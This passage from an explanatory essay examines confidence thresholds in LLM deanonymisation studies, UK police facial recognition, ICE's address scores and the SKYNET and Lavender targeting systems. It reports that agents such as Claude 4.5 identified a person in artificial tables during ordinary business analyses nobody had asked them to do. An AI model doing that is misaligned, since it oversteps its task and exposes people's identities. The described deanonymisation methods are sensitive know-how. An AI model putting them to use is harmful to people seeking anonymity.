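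Removing web search had opposite effects on different models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash became more cautious. The share of interviews with a high-confidence name fell from 39.4% to 12.3% for Kimi K3 and from 35.2% to 5.6% for GLM-5.3 Flash, but more than 93% of those names were still correct. Without search, an operator using these models would lose recall but hardly any precision.

Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash suggested far fewer names than with it, but labelled 60.5% of them "High" or "Very High", up from 14.9%. The precision of its "Very High" names dropped from 99% to 55%. An operator who had tested the model with search and then used it without could not have told from the labels that they had become less reliable.

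### Confidence in numbers

A numerical confidence score can be just as far from the actual probability of being right. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, with no web search or list of candidates. The models also stated a confidence between 0 and 1. On recent public texts, including academic reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 27% of the time, but its average confidence was 17%.

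The model's confidence scores were badly calibrated but ranked its answers very well. Answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time. An operator who took the scores literally would expect three in four names at the lower end of that range to be wrong and might discard them all, but one who had tested the model on texts with known authors would accept them. These answers made up a quarter of the total and would contain about four fifths of all the right names. Only about 7% of the remaining answers would be right.

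Confident mistakes were rare for the best models. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence. The share was 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the highest average confidence of all the models tested despite naming very few authors correctly. A high confidence score was therefore much less useful to an operator using the weaker model.

### Tests on real anonymous people

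The experiments so far had known answers, but Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify people in a real anonymised dataset. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li selected 24 of the scientists' interviews that mentioned published work. A model with web search then looked for the publications and rated each candidate from "very low" to "very high".

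Seven interviews received a "very high" match, and Li confirmed six of them by hand. For the seventh, the project's main paper was probably still under review, although the model had found earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. With the label, Li had only seven interviews to check instead of 24, which matters when checking a match takes more work than searching for it.

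Lermen and colleagues' agent named 11 people from 33 of the interviews, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) confirmed six cases in the same dataset, but they can't tell whether these are the same people as in Li's cases. None of these researchers had a list of the true identities. They confirmed matches by comparing the interviews with public information, largely as the models had, so a coincidence that misled a model could also mislead them.

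Wen and Li ran a smaller model over all 1,250 interviews. It first reported a high-confidence answer for 124 of them, but in 60 cases it had found the published dataset instead of a person. It eventually named somebody for 72 interviews, and 42 of these passed a stricter test that required the same name in at least three of four runs. A second method added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the dataset. Although an answer that changes between runs isn't necessarily wrong, a single high-confidence label was less reliable here than it was for the strongest models on the invented interviews.

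In other experiments, Ko and colleagues tested whether agents could link people at all, without a confidence filter. They repeated the Netflix attack with pools of 1,000 users. When the attacker knew only two ratings, with slightly wrong scores and dates, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right person 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0–60.2% for the original method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97% of the time, so GPT-5's advantage was greatest when evidence was scarce.

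Agents also linked people when nobody had asked them to. Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 did ordinary business analyses of pairs of artificial tables, with ten records in each table and one person who appeared in both. Claude 4.5 named that person in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0–25%.

### Would it work on people who are hiding?

The people in these tests were mostly easy to find. The Hacker News users had made their identities public, and people who do that probably reveal more in their posts than people with something to hide. Lermen and colleagues say their recall figures may be too high for this reason. More than half of the interviewees in Wen and Li's test were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors.

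The invented interviews may also contain more clues than real ones. The model that wrote them was told to include as many facts about the person as it naturally could, and it included about half of those available. Thirty human judges could not tell the interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time. But they judged whether the text sounded human, which is little evidence of whether a real person would disclose as much. The strongest configurations identified nearly half of the invented interviewees. Wen and Li verified 3.4% in the real dataset, but they used a weaker model and a stricter rule for counting identifications.

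Memorisation could also explain the high scores, because the models may have been trained on posts that link an account to a name. Even without web access, three models in Wen and Li's test identified 15–28% of interviewees. But Lermen and colleagues point out that extra reasoning improved their results, which memory alone would not explain, and that LinkedIn profiles are probably missing from most training data.

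Desai and colleagues have stronger evidence. They tested models on 15,136 anonymous reviews from the 2020 ICML, a machine-learning conference, which they could access because one of them had been a programme chair. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, so a model can identify a text's author without having seen the text, or its link to a name, before.

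The model does need to be familiar with the author from other sources. Fable 5.2 rated its familiarity with the reviewers from 0 to 3. It named none of those it rated 0 and was right on 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 69% of comments by people with more than 500 recent posts in the same forum, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Identification from a single text therefore threatens mainly people who have written a lot in public. Search extends the threat to others if there is information about them to find.

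This suggests recall would be lower for people who are hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept this but argue that the false positive rate should stay the same for real targets. They see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker would make more wrong guesses about an average internet user than about the people in their tests. Someone who reveals less gives the model less evidence, so it should be less confident and abstain.

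Some models behave this way. When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash lost access to search, they had less evidence and answered less often, with almost the same precision. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, however, became overconfident without search. One threshold can also produce very different error rates for different groups, as the difference between professors and actors shows. The argument assumes that the model is well calibrated on the new population, and an operator would have to test that.

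People trying to stay anonymous may also deliberately give false details. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in some of their interviews with plausible false ones. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, a larger drop than from any other edit to the text, but smaller than when they instructed the models to protect privacy. Several models flagged the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and kept the name they had already inferred. This helped when the name was right, but dismissing contrary evidence could also keep confidence high in a wrong name. Wen and Li do not report precision for these altered interviews.

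Lermen and colleagues conclude that a guess from their attack is likely to be right in any setting, but precision could still fall in a new setting even if the error rates stayed exactly the same, because their formula for precision also includes recall. In the example with a mismatch rate of 0.02 and a false positive rate of 0.01, suppose that careful targets lower recall from 0.5 to 0.05. Precision then falls from 96% to 71% if everyone has a match, and from 82% to 31% if one person in ten does, because the attack makes as many mistakes as before but finds fewer correct matches. The operator could raise the confidence threshold again, but would need known cases from the same cautious population to work out by how much.

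## How do police and immigration agencies set and use confidence thresholds?

Police forces choose thresholds for searches that can end in an arrest, whereas researchers in the re-identification studies chose them after the fact to calculate what an attacker could gain. In retrospective facial recognition, police compare a photo of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, with photos of people they have arrested before. British forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry) in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. Finding a suspect is a legitimate aim, so the main harm here is to people who are wrongly matched because they look like someone else.

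### From a face to a list of leads

Face recognition software turns each face into a series of numbers, compares it with the series for every photo in the database, and gives each pair a similarity score. Two settings determine which photos an officer sees. One is how many of the closest photos go on the candidate list, for example 200. The other is a threshold, the lowest score a photo can have and still be listed.

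Without a threshold, the search always returns a full list of 200 candidates, even if the person isn't in the database. If the database holds one photo of the person, at least 199 of those candidates are wrong. A threshold allows the search to return no candidates, which is how a face search abstains.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the Cognitec software used by the Police National Database. The testers searched for photos of 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photos. In 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the database, the closest match was the right person 3,510 times. With a threshold of 0.9, the software returned the right person in 91.9% of those searches, and returned nobody in any of the 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database. However, the volunteers' photos were sharp and showed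 the whole face, unlike many crime-scene images.

A score is one program's measure of how alike two photos are, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that they show the same person. Other programs use different scales. ID Tech reports that in an earlier test by the same laboratory, software from the Japanese company NEC produced no false positives at a threshold of 0.64. For software from Idemia, which the Home Office wants to use in a new national service, the laboratory found no errors in any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

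Even on one scale, the same score can mean different chances of being right, because those chances depend on how often the wanted person is in the database (the base rate). With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 4%, if half the people police look for are in the database, about 96% of the searches that return a candidate have found the right person, but if only one in twenty is, that share falls to 56%.

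The same problem makes published error rates hard to interpret. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial of live facial recognition, which checks passers-by against a list of wanted people. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the trial led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. The first figure is close to a false positive rate, while the second is more informative about precision. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

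### A threshold raised and lowered again

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that their facial recognition database search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher confidence threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

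At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces treated the missing 10,500 as lost leads. But a possible match is only a photo that scored above the threshold, and the published figures don't show how many of the missing matches were correct.

The answer could lie almost anywhere between two extremes. At one extreme, suppose the higher threshold worked as well as 0.9 did in the laboratory, with a recall of 91.9% and no false positives. Since 14% of searches returned a match, only about 15 of every 100 would have been for someone in the database. The lower threshold would have found all 15, but it would also have returned only wrong matches in another 41 searches. With the higher threshold, the police would have missed one correct match while avoiding the wrong matches in those 41 searches.

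At the other extreme, crime-scene images might be so poor that correct matches usually get low scores. All 42 missing results could then have included the right person, and the higher threshold would have lost three quarters of the suspects the system could find.

Scottish figures make the second extreme hard to believe. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found evidence of a positive match in only 81 of 4,006 searches, about 2%. Those searches covered a second database as well as the national one, and officers may not have recorded every success. Still, if the Scottish rate is even roughly typical, most searches that returned a possible match did not find the right person. The forces could have settled the matter by following up a sample of searches at each threshold and counting the confirmed matches, but Wilding and Boffey mention no such count.

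#### Publication and the government's reply

The Home Office published the laboratory's findings on 4 December 2025, with plans to expand police use of facial recognition. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had heard of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

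The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. It was almost certainly lower than 0.9, because the Home Office says recall is over 99% at the setting police use, and the software had lower recall than that at 0.9 even with the laboratory's good photos.

The government's main reply to the findings was that staff review every match. A specially trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. Both must treat it as intelligence and look for other evidence before they act. The Home Office said the forces had reissued their guidance and it had bought a new algorithm, which could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to look at how forces use the system.

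The inspectorate reported in November 2026, a week after the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. Police forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of those searches returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. That share is higher than it was before the brief change of threshold.

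The inspectors' findings weaken the government's reply. According to their report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some didn't make enough other enquiries before acting on a possible match, and in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on one. Some users had also uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. Human review is therefore uneven in practice, even though it is compulsory. The laboratory didn't test this review either. Its report covers only the algorithm and leaves out any correction of bias by reviewers.

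### One threshold, different error rates

A single threshold can produce far more false matches in some groups than in others, because the software gives higher scores to pairs of strangers in those groups. The laboratory's results show this at two threshold settings.

| Group | False positive rate at 0.8 | Recall at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

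Suppose one in ten of the people police search for is in the database, and the software finds 95% of those who are, regardless of race. At a threshold of 0.8, searches that returned someone would find the right person 99.6% of the time for White subjects and 66% of the time for Black subjects. An officer who had learned to trust such matches from experience with White suspects would be wrong about a third of the time when trusting matches for Black suspects.

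The overall rate for Black subjects averages 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, so the gap between Black and White subjects in practice depends heavily on how many of the suspects are women. The rate for White subjects is based on very few errors. Even if all 3,914 searches had been for White people, a rate of 0.04% would mean fewer than two errors. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but there are too few errors to tell whether the rate for Black subjects is 50 times as high or 200 times.

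The test also used a database about one-hundredth the size of the one the police use, and each additional photo is another chance to match a stranger. If that chance were the same for every photo, a false positive rate of 0.04% would grow to about 4%, and a rate of 0.4% to about 33%. A rate of 5.5% would grow to more than 99%, so almost every search for a person who wasn't in the database would return a match. This is a crude extrapolation, since the police database has a different mix of people and the mix affects the error rates. But it gives reason to doubt the Home Office's description of the bias as confined to "a limited set of circumstances".

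#### What a higher threshold does to the gaps

At a threshold of 0.9, the software wrongly flagged nobody from any group, which closed the gap in false positives but opened one in recall. Without a threshold, it had found almost everyone. At 0.9 it missed 2% of Asian subjects, 9% of White subjects and 13% of Black subjects. Misses harm innocent people less than false positives do, because a miss doesn't flag anyone. Police also use the system to identify people who are missing or have died, and misses matter more in those cases.

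Abstention can also make the answers a system still gives less accurate for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on five collections of images and texts, then discarded the least confident answers. Average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups tended to widen, and accuracy for some groups fell as the classifier abstained more.

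One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photos appeared against water, so a classifier could learn to rely on the background. It may then be confidently wrong about a waterbird in a forest, and right only when its confidence is low. Raising the threshold removes those low-confidence correct answers first. Suppose such a classifier correctly identifies 40 of 100 waterbirds in forests, but only four of the 20 on which it is most confident. If an operator keeps only those 20 answers, accuracy for this group falls from 40% to 20%, while accuracy for the other birds rises.

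Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for confidence scores with a symmetric, well-behaved distribution. Abstention helps a group if the classifier was already right about more than half of its members, and hurts it if the classifier was right about fewer. When they trained classifiers to be about equally accurate for all groups before any abstention, raising the threshold helped every group. None of their systems searched for faces, but an agency that reports only how a higher threshold affects average accuracy could overlook a group for which it lowers accuracy.

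Better software can reduce the conflict between yield and fairness. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the laboratory tested a version from 2020, which Cognitec had since updated several times. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in a 2024 version. Large gaps remain even in very accurate systems. CaraComp cites a finding that the most accurate system of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

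### When officers treat a lead as proof

A low threshold can be reasonable when the crime is serious and an officer can quickly rule out a wrong candidate, because even an unlikely lead is then worth checking. This follows from the earlier rule for checking answers, but that rule depends on the check always revealing whether the answer is right.

Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, after a search of the national database matched him with footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. He was working at home in Southampton when officers arrived and handcuffed him. Choudhury said that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered evidence that he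 had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers still took him into custody and held him for almost ten hours.

Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said investigating officers had made their own visual assessment after the search and that racial profiling had played no part, although it had told Choudhury that bias in the software might have contributed. If that account is right, a person reviewed and approved the match, so the safeguard worked as the government describes it up to the point where officers should have looked for other evidence.

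An officer's check of a face match adds less evidence than it seems to, because the software has already selected photos that resemble the suspect. If only one photo in a million looks enough like the suspect to fool an officer, a database of 19 million photos would contain about 19 of them, and a good search would put those at the top of the list. The officer's judgement and the similarity score therefore overlap, and they shouldn't be counted as two independent reasons to make an arrest. Evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance, such as Choudhury's work meetings, would have been independent.

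He was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept his custody photo. The inspectors later found that forces were still holding custody photos they should have deleted. Each of these photos gives a search another chance to return a lookalike, and most of the people pictured have little reason to expect that a search could match them.

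It is unclear how often face recognition errors lead to wrongful arrests. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. But Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that Bot Mutiny quotes, says police do not log their use of the system, so people may become suspects without learning why. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after face recognition errors by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he hadn't committed. We can't calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many arrests followed a match.

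### An address score in immigration enforcement

The British system at least has published error rates from a laboratory, but there are none for ELITE, a tool the software company Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ELITE shows possible targets for deportation on a map, with a file on each person and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for their current address. Officers can use the map to find areas where many targets seem to live.

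In a lawsuit over immigration arrests in Oregon, an ICE officer testified that even a score of 100% from ELITE can be wrong. A calibrated score of exactly 100% would never be wrong. The testimony doesn't show how far off the scores are, because a tool that rounds 99.6% up to 100% would also be wrong occasionally. ELITE may still rank addresses well, in which case officers could learn which scores make a visit worthwhile.

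The officer's team also reportedly had a daily arrest target, and such a target makes even addresses with low scores worth visiting. Suppose ten people each have an address on the same street with a score of 30, and the scores are calibrated, so each address has a 30% chance of being right, independently of the others. Officers who visit all ten can expect to find three of the people and have a 97% chance of finding at least one. That makes the street a good choice for a team that needs arrests, even though about seven of the visits would be to the wrong home. If addresses with a score of 30 were right only 5% of the time, the chance of finding anyone would drop to 40%, and nine or ten of the visits would probably be to the wrong home. Officers who see only the scores can't tell which of these situations they are in.

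The score also covers only the address. It doesn't show whether the person who opens the door is the one on the map, or whether officers have legal grounds for an arrest. In February 2026 the judge in the Oregon case, Mustafa Kasubhai, barred immigration officers from making arrests in the state without a warrant unless they had probable cause to believe that the person would escape before they could get one. The order doesn't set an accuracy standard for the scores officers use to find people.

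No public evidence shows whether ELITE's score is calibrated. ICE could test it by recording, for each range of scores, how often officers found that the target lived at the address. The records would have to include some addresses that officers would normally skip, because the test would otherwise cover only the scores and neighbourhoods that officers already favour.

When British police chose their threshold, they had test results showing that a higher one would wrongly flag fewer people. They returned to the lower one because it produced more leads, with no published count of how many of those leads were right. This is what one would expect of operators who bear only part of the harm from their errors, although the police also had a legitimate worry about missing real suspects. Neither country's agency has shown how often a lead is right at the scores its officers act on.

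## What happens when people are selected for attack by score?

A strike on the wrong person can't be reversed, whereas police can release someone they have wrongly arrested. Leaks and interviews have revealed some error rates for two systems that score people as possible members of armed groups. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed SKYNET to look for al-Qaeda couriers among phone users in Pakistan. Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender helped the army choose whom to kill in Gaza.

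### SKYNET and the value of missing half the couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 leaked NSA slides from June 2012. The analysts knew of a few phones used by couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and never left the region. They worked from metadata, which shows when, where and with whom a phone communicates but not what anyone says, and used 80 measurements of travel, contacts and daily routine. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015), a related presentation lists warning signs such as frequent changes of SIM card, overnight trips and phones that only receive calls.

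The analysts tested with seven courier phones. They set one aside, trained a detector on the other six, and checked how well it found the seventh among 100,000 random Pakistani phones. They repeated this for each of the seven, assuming that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. Their first detector, which compared each phone with the average courier, performed poorly. It had to flag at least 20% of the random phones to catch half the couriers.

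A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, did far better. According to the slides, such methods raise very few false alarms if they are allowed to miss half the couriers. This is the case for selective prediction, which gives up recall to reduce false positives. The analysts then added training data from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, keeping only phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

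| Detector | False positive rate when it misses half the couriers | Monitored phones in the top 500 | Monitored phones in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with the added phones | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The last two columns count phones that the NSA already had under surveillance. The figures for random choice imply that about 70,000 of the 55 million phones were in this group. The top 100 included six of them, 46 times as many as chance would produce, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track.

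This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a monitored phone may not belong to a courier. The Intercept found members of Pakistan's intelligence service among the top results, alongside alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The NSA may also have been monitoring some of the phones it added to the training data, in which case some of the phones the detector found were ones it had been trained on.

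### A tiny error rate across 55 million phones

Across 55 million phones, the detector wrongly flags about 99,000 people at a false positive rate of 0.18%, and about 4,400 at a rate of 0.008%. Precision, the share of flagged people who are couriers, also depends on how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, which is purely an assumption, the detector would find 500 of them, and precision would be about 0.5% at the first rate and 10% at the second.

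| Assumed number of couriers | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

If the detector found 500 couriers, it could make only about 55 false positives, or one per million phones, and still reach 90% precision. A test on 100,000 random phones cannot measure a rate that low, since one false positive in the test corresponds to 550 in the full population. The 0.008% false positive rate is based on about eight phones, so the true number of people wrongly flagged could plausibly be between 1,900 and 8,700.

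The recall figure is even less certain. A threshold that flags three or four of seven couriers might flag anywhere from 10% to 90% of couriers in general, even if the seven were a random sample.

The seven couriers whose phones the NSA already knew were probably not representative of couriers in general. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative, and its validation inadequate. The known couriers may have worked for the same few people and had similar habits, which would make finding the seventh from the other six much easier than finding a courier from an unknown network.

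An operator can set a higher threshold than the one in this calculation. The analysts looked at the top 500 phones, about a tenth of the number that the 0.008% setting would flag, and precision may have been higher among them. But of the phones that travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden.

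A journalist who meets militants may well travel and make calls like a courier. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda, but the slide labels him a member, and he was already on a US watch list. If the watch list was wrong about him, an analyst who used it to check the detector would have counted the detector's error as a success.

#### Did the scores lead to strikes?

The slides don't show that a high score led directly to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* notes that the journalist Martin Robbins questioned whether anyone had used SKYNET for targeting. The article describes it as more likely that such tools are one of several sources for human analysts and commanders. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, did say in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", though that doesn't mean metadata alone. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept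 how it used SKYNET's results.

How the list is used matters more here than its error rate. If analysts only monitored the phones, a precision of 10% could be excellent, provided that finding one courier justifies monitoring ten phones. If someone ordered strikes on the same list without further evidence, nine out of ten would target the wrong person.

The laws of war set no numerical threshold for deciding whether a person may be attacked. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an international treaty, requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not define how much doubt is enough. The US military's legal manual at the time did not define this either. It rejected such a presumption and required commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had.

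### Lavender and the 90% sample

In Gaza, the dispute is about how much was done between scoring a person and attacking them. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They described a system that rates almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses can raise a person's rating. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names.

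The army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without reviewing the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to check that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

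The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this account. In a statement to the Guardian, they said they do not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Under their directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with earlier statements by the army's own officers. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find "new terrorists" and said his team ranked the results and chose a threshold. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the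 IDF do not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

It is harder to settle whether analysts really verified each target. The officers spoke anonymously, and their accounts differ on important details. One said that mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which would have left little time for the automatic approval to have any effect. Another said that the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list only some weeks into the war. The system marked 37,000 people, but no source claims that the army attacked them all.

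#### What the sample could show

The 90% is the precision of the list, not a rating of 90. At that precision, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be on the list by mistake. The sample size was not a serious weakness. If it had 300 names, the true precision would probably be between 86% and 93%.

Lavender's precision could be so much higher than SKYNET's because its targets were much more common. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that a military intelligence database from 2025 named 47,653 people, about 2% of Gaza's population, as active in the two armed wings. If that list is right and 90% of the people Lavender marked were on it, Lavender would have found about 70% of the militants and wrongly marked about 0.16% of everyone else.

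That is close to SKYNET's false positive rate of 0.18%, at which precision was 0.5% if there were 1,000 couriers. Lavender was looking for one person in 48, and SKYNET for one in 55,000. (The comparison is rough. The database is newer than Lavender's list, people joined and died in between, and the journalists could not verify the captured documents behind it.)

Precision also doesn't count the other people in the building. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the IDF says it weighs the expected harm of each strike individually. Under the lower limit, ten strikes could kill up to 150 bystanders even if all ten targets were militants.

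### Who counted as a militant?

A precision figure depends on what counts as a right answer. The sample was reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. One of +972 Magazine's sources asked whether someone who had left the group, or who helped it without pay, was an operative. Suppose 90% of the people on a list are affiliated with Hamas, and a third of those are civilian employees. Then only 60% of the people on the list are fighters, but checkers who count any affiliation as correct will still report 90% precision.

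A loose definition also affects the scores. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the label "Hamas operative" was applied in the training data to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. The system would therefore have learned to give high ratings to civilians with similar communication patterns. B. said that when the army used a broader definition, police officers and civil defence staff began to appear on the list.

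The training method can also distort the scores. Human Rights Watch infers from the 2023 lecture that the system learned from people the army already suspected and from an unlabeled general population. SKYNET's analysts did much the same when they treated random Pakistanis as non-couriers. Such a system learns to predict who resembles the known cases. If the army knew a random third of all militants, a person with a 90% chance of being a militant would have only a 30% chance of being on its list of known militants. The raw scores would be a third of the true probabilities, but still in the right order.

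A check against good labels can show whether the ranking works, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in saying that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". However, the known militants were not a random sample. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and they were most of the people Lavender was supposed to find. A profile learned from more senior militants may fit junior ones badly, and it may fit some civilians better.

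Checking the scores against the results of strikes would not have solved this. The 2025 investigation found that soldiers often recorded dead civilians as militants, and an intelligence source said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The newspaper Haaretz had earlier found that only 10 of the 200 "terrorists" one division was said to have killed could be confirmed as Hamas operatives.

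The count of dead militants depended heavily on the standard of proof. In late 2024, the army's Southern Command estimated, largely from officers' testimony, that about 17,000 militants were dead. The intelligence database, which includes specific evidence for each death counted as certain, had only about 8,900 in May 2025, including 1,570 probable deaths. Sources familiar with the database said that the real number was likely to be higher. The army at first did not dispute these figures, then told the Guardian that they were incorrect.

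### What happens when the threshold moves

The 90% figure applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that officers were under constant pressure from their superiors to produce more names, and that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets.

Suppose that 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are militants. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, half of whom are militants. Precision for the whole list falls to 72%, and the number of people wrongly marked rises from 2,000 to 10,500. But officers who lower the threshold because they have used up the old list are choosing only from the 17,000 new names, half of which are mistakes. These numbers are invented, since the precision of Lavender's lower ratings is not public. As long as a higher rating means a higher chance of being a militant, the people added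 by lowering the threshold will always be less likely to be militants than those already on the list.

Commanders may not have been able to see this happening. In the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Dwoskin (2024) reports that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could look up the information behind a prediction, but a commander who sees only a list of targets cannot tell someone who barely passed the threshold from someone with the highest rating.

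A correct score can still lead to the wrong person, as with the address scores in ICE's ELITE. Lavender linked people to phones, and B. said most of its mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. If 90% of the profiles are right and the phone is still with its owner 90% of the time, only 81% of strikes will be aimed at a militant.

### Measured precision as a reason to stop checking

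The Washington Post reported that before the war, officers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender. The army cut this to one when the war began. A person familiar with the practice considered that acceptable in wartime, but said "then they sometimes cut all the work". Some soldiers attacked people without any confirmation, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

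The officers who defended this to +972 Magazine spoke in terms of error rates. One said of an uncertain case that "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it". B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and his worry about human judgement is reasonable. Another officer thought only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time.

The earlier rule for checking shows what that last view implies. An operator who is 90% sure should skip a check only if the burden of checking is more than a tenth of the harm of acting on a wrong name. The Washington Post reported that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. Skipping a five-hour check therefore makes sense only if the operator considers killing the wrong person a smaller loss than 50 hours of an analyst's work. For a three-minute check, the figure is half an hour.

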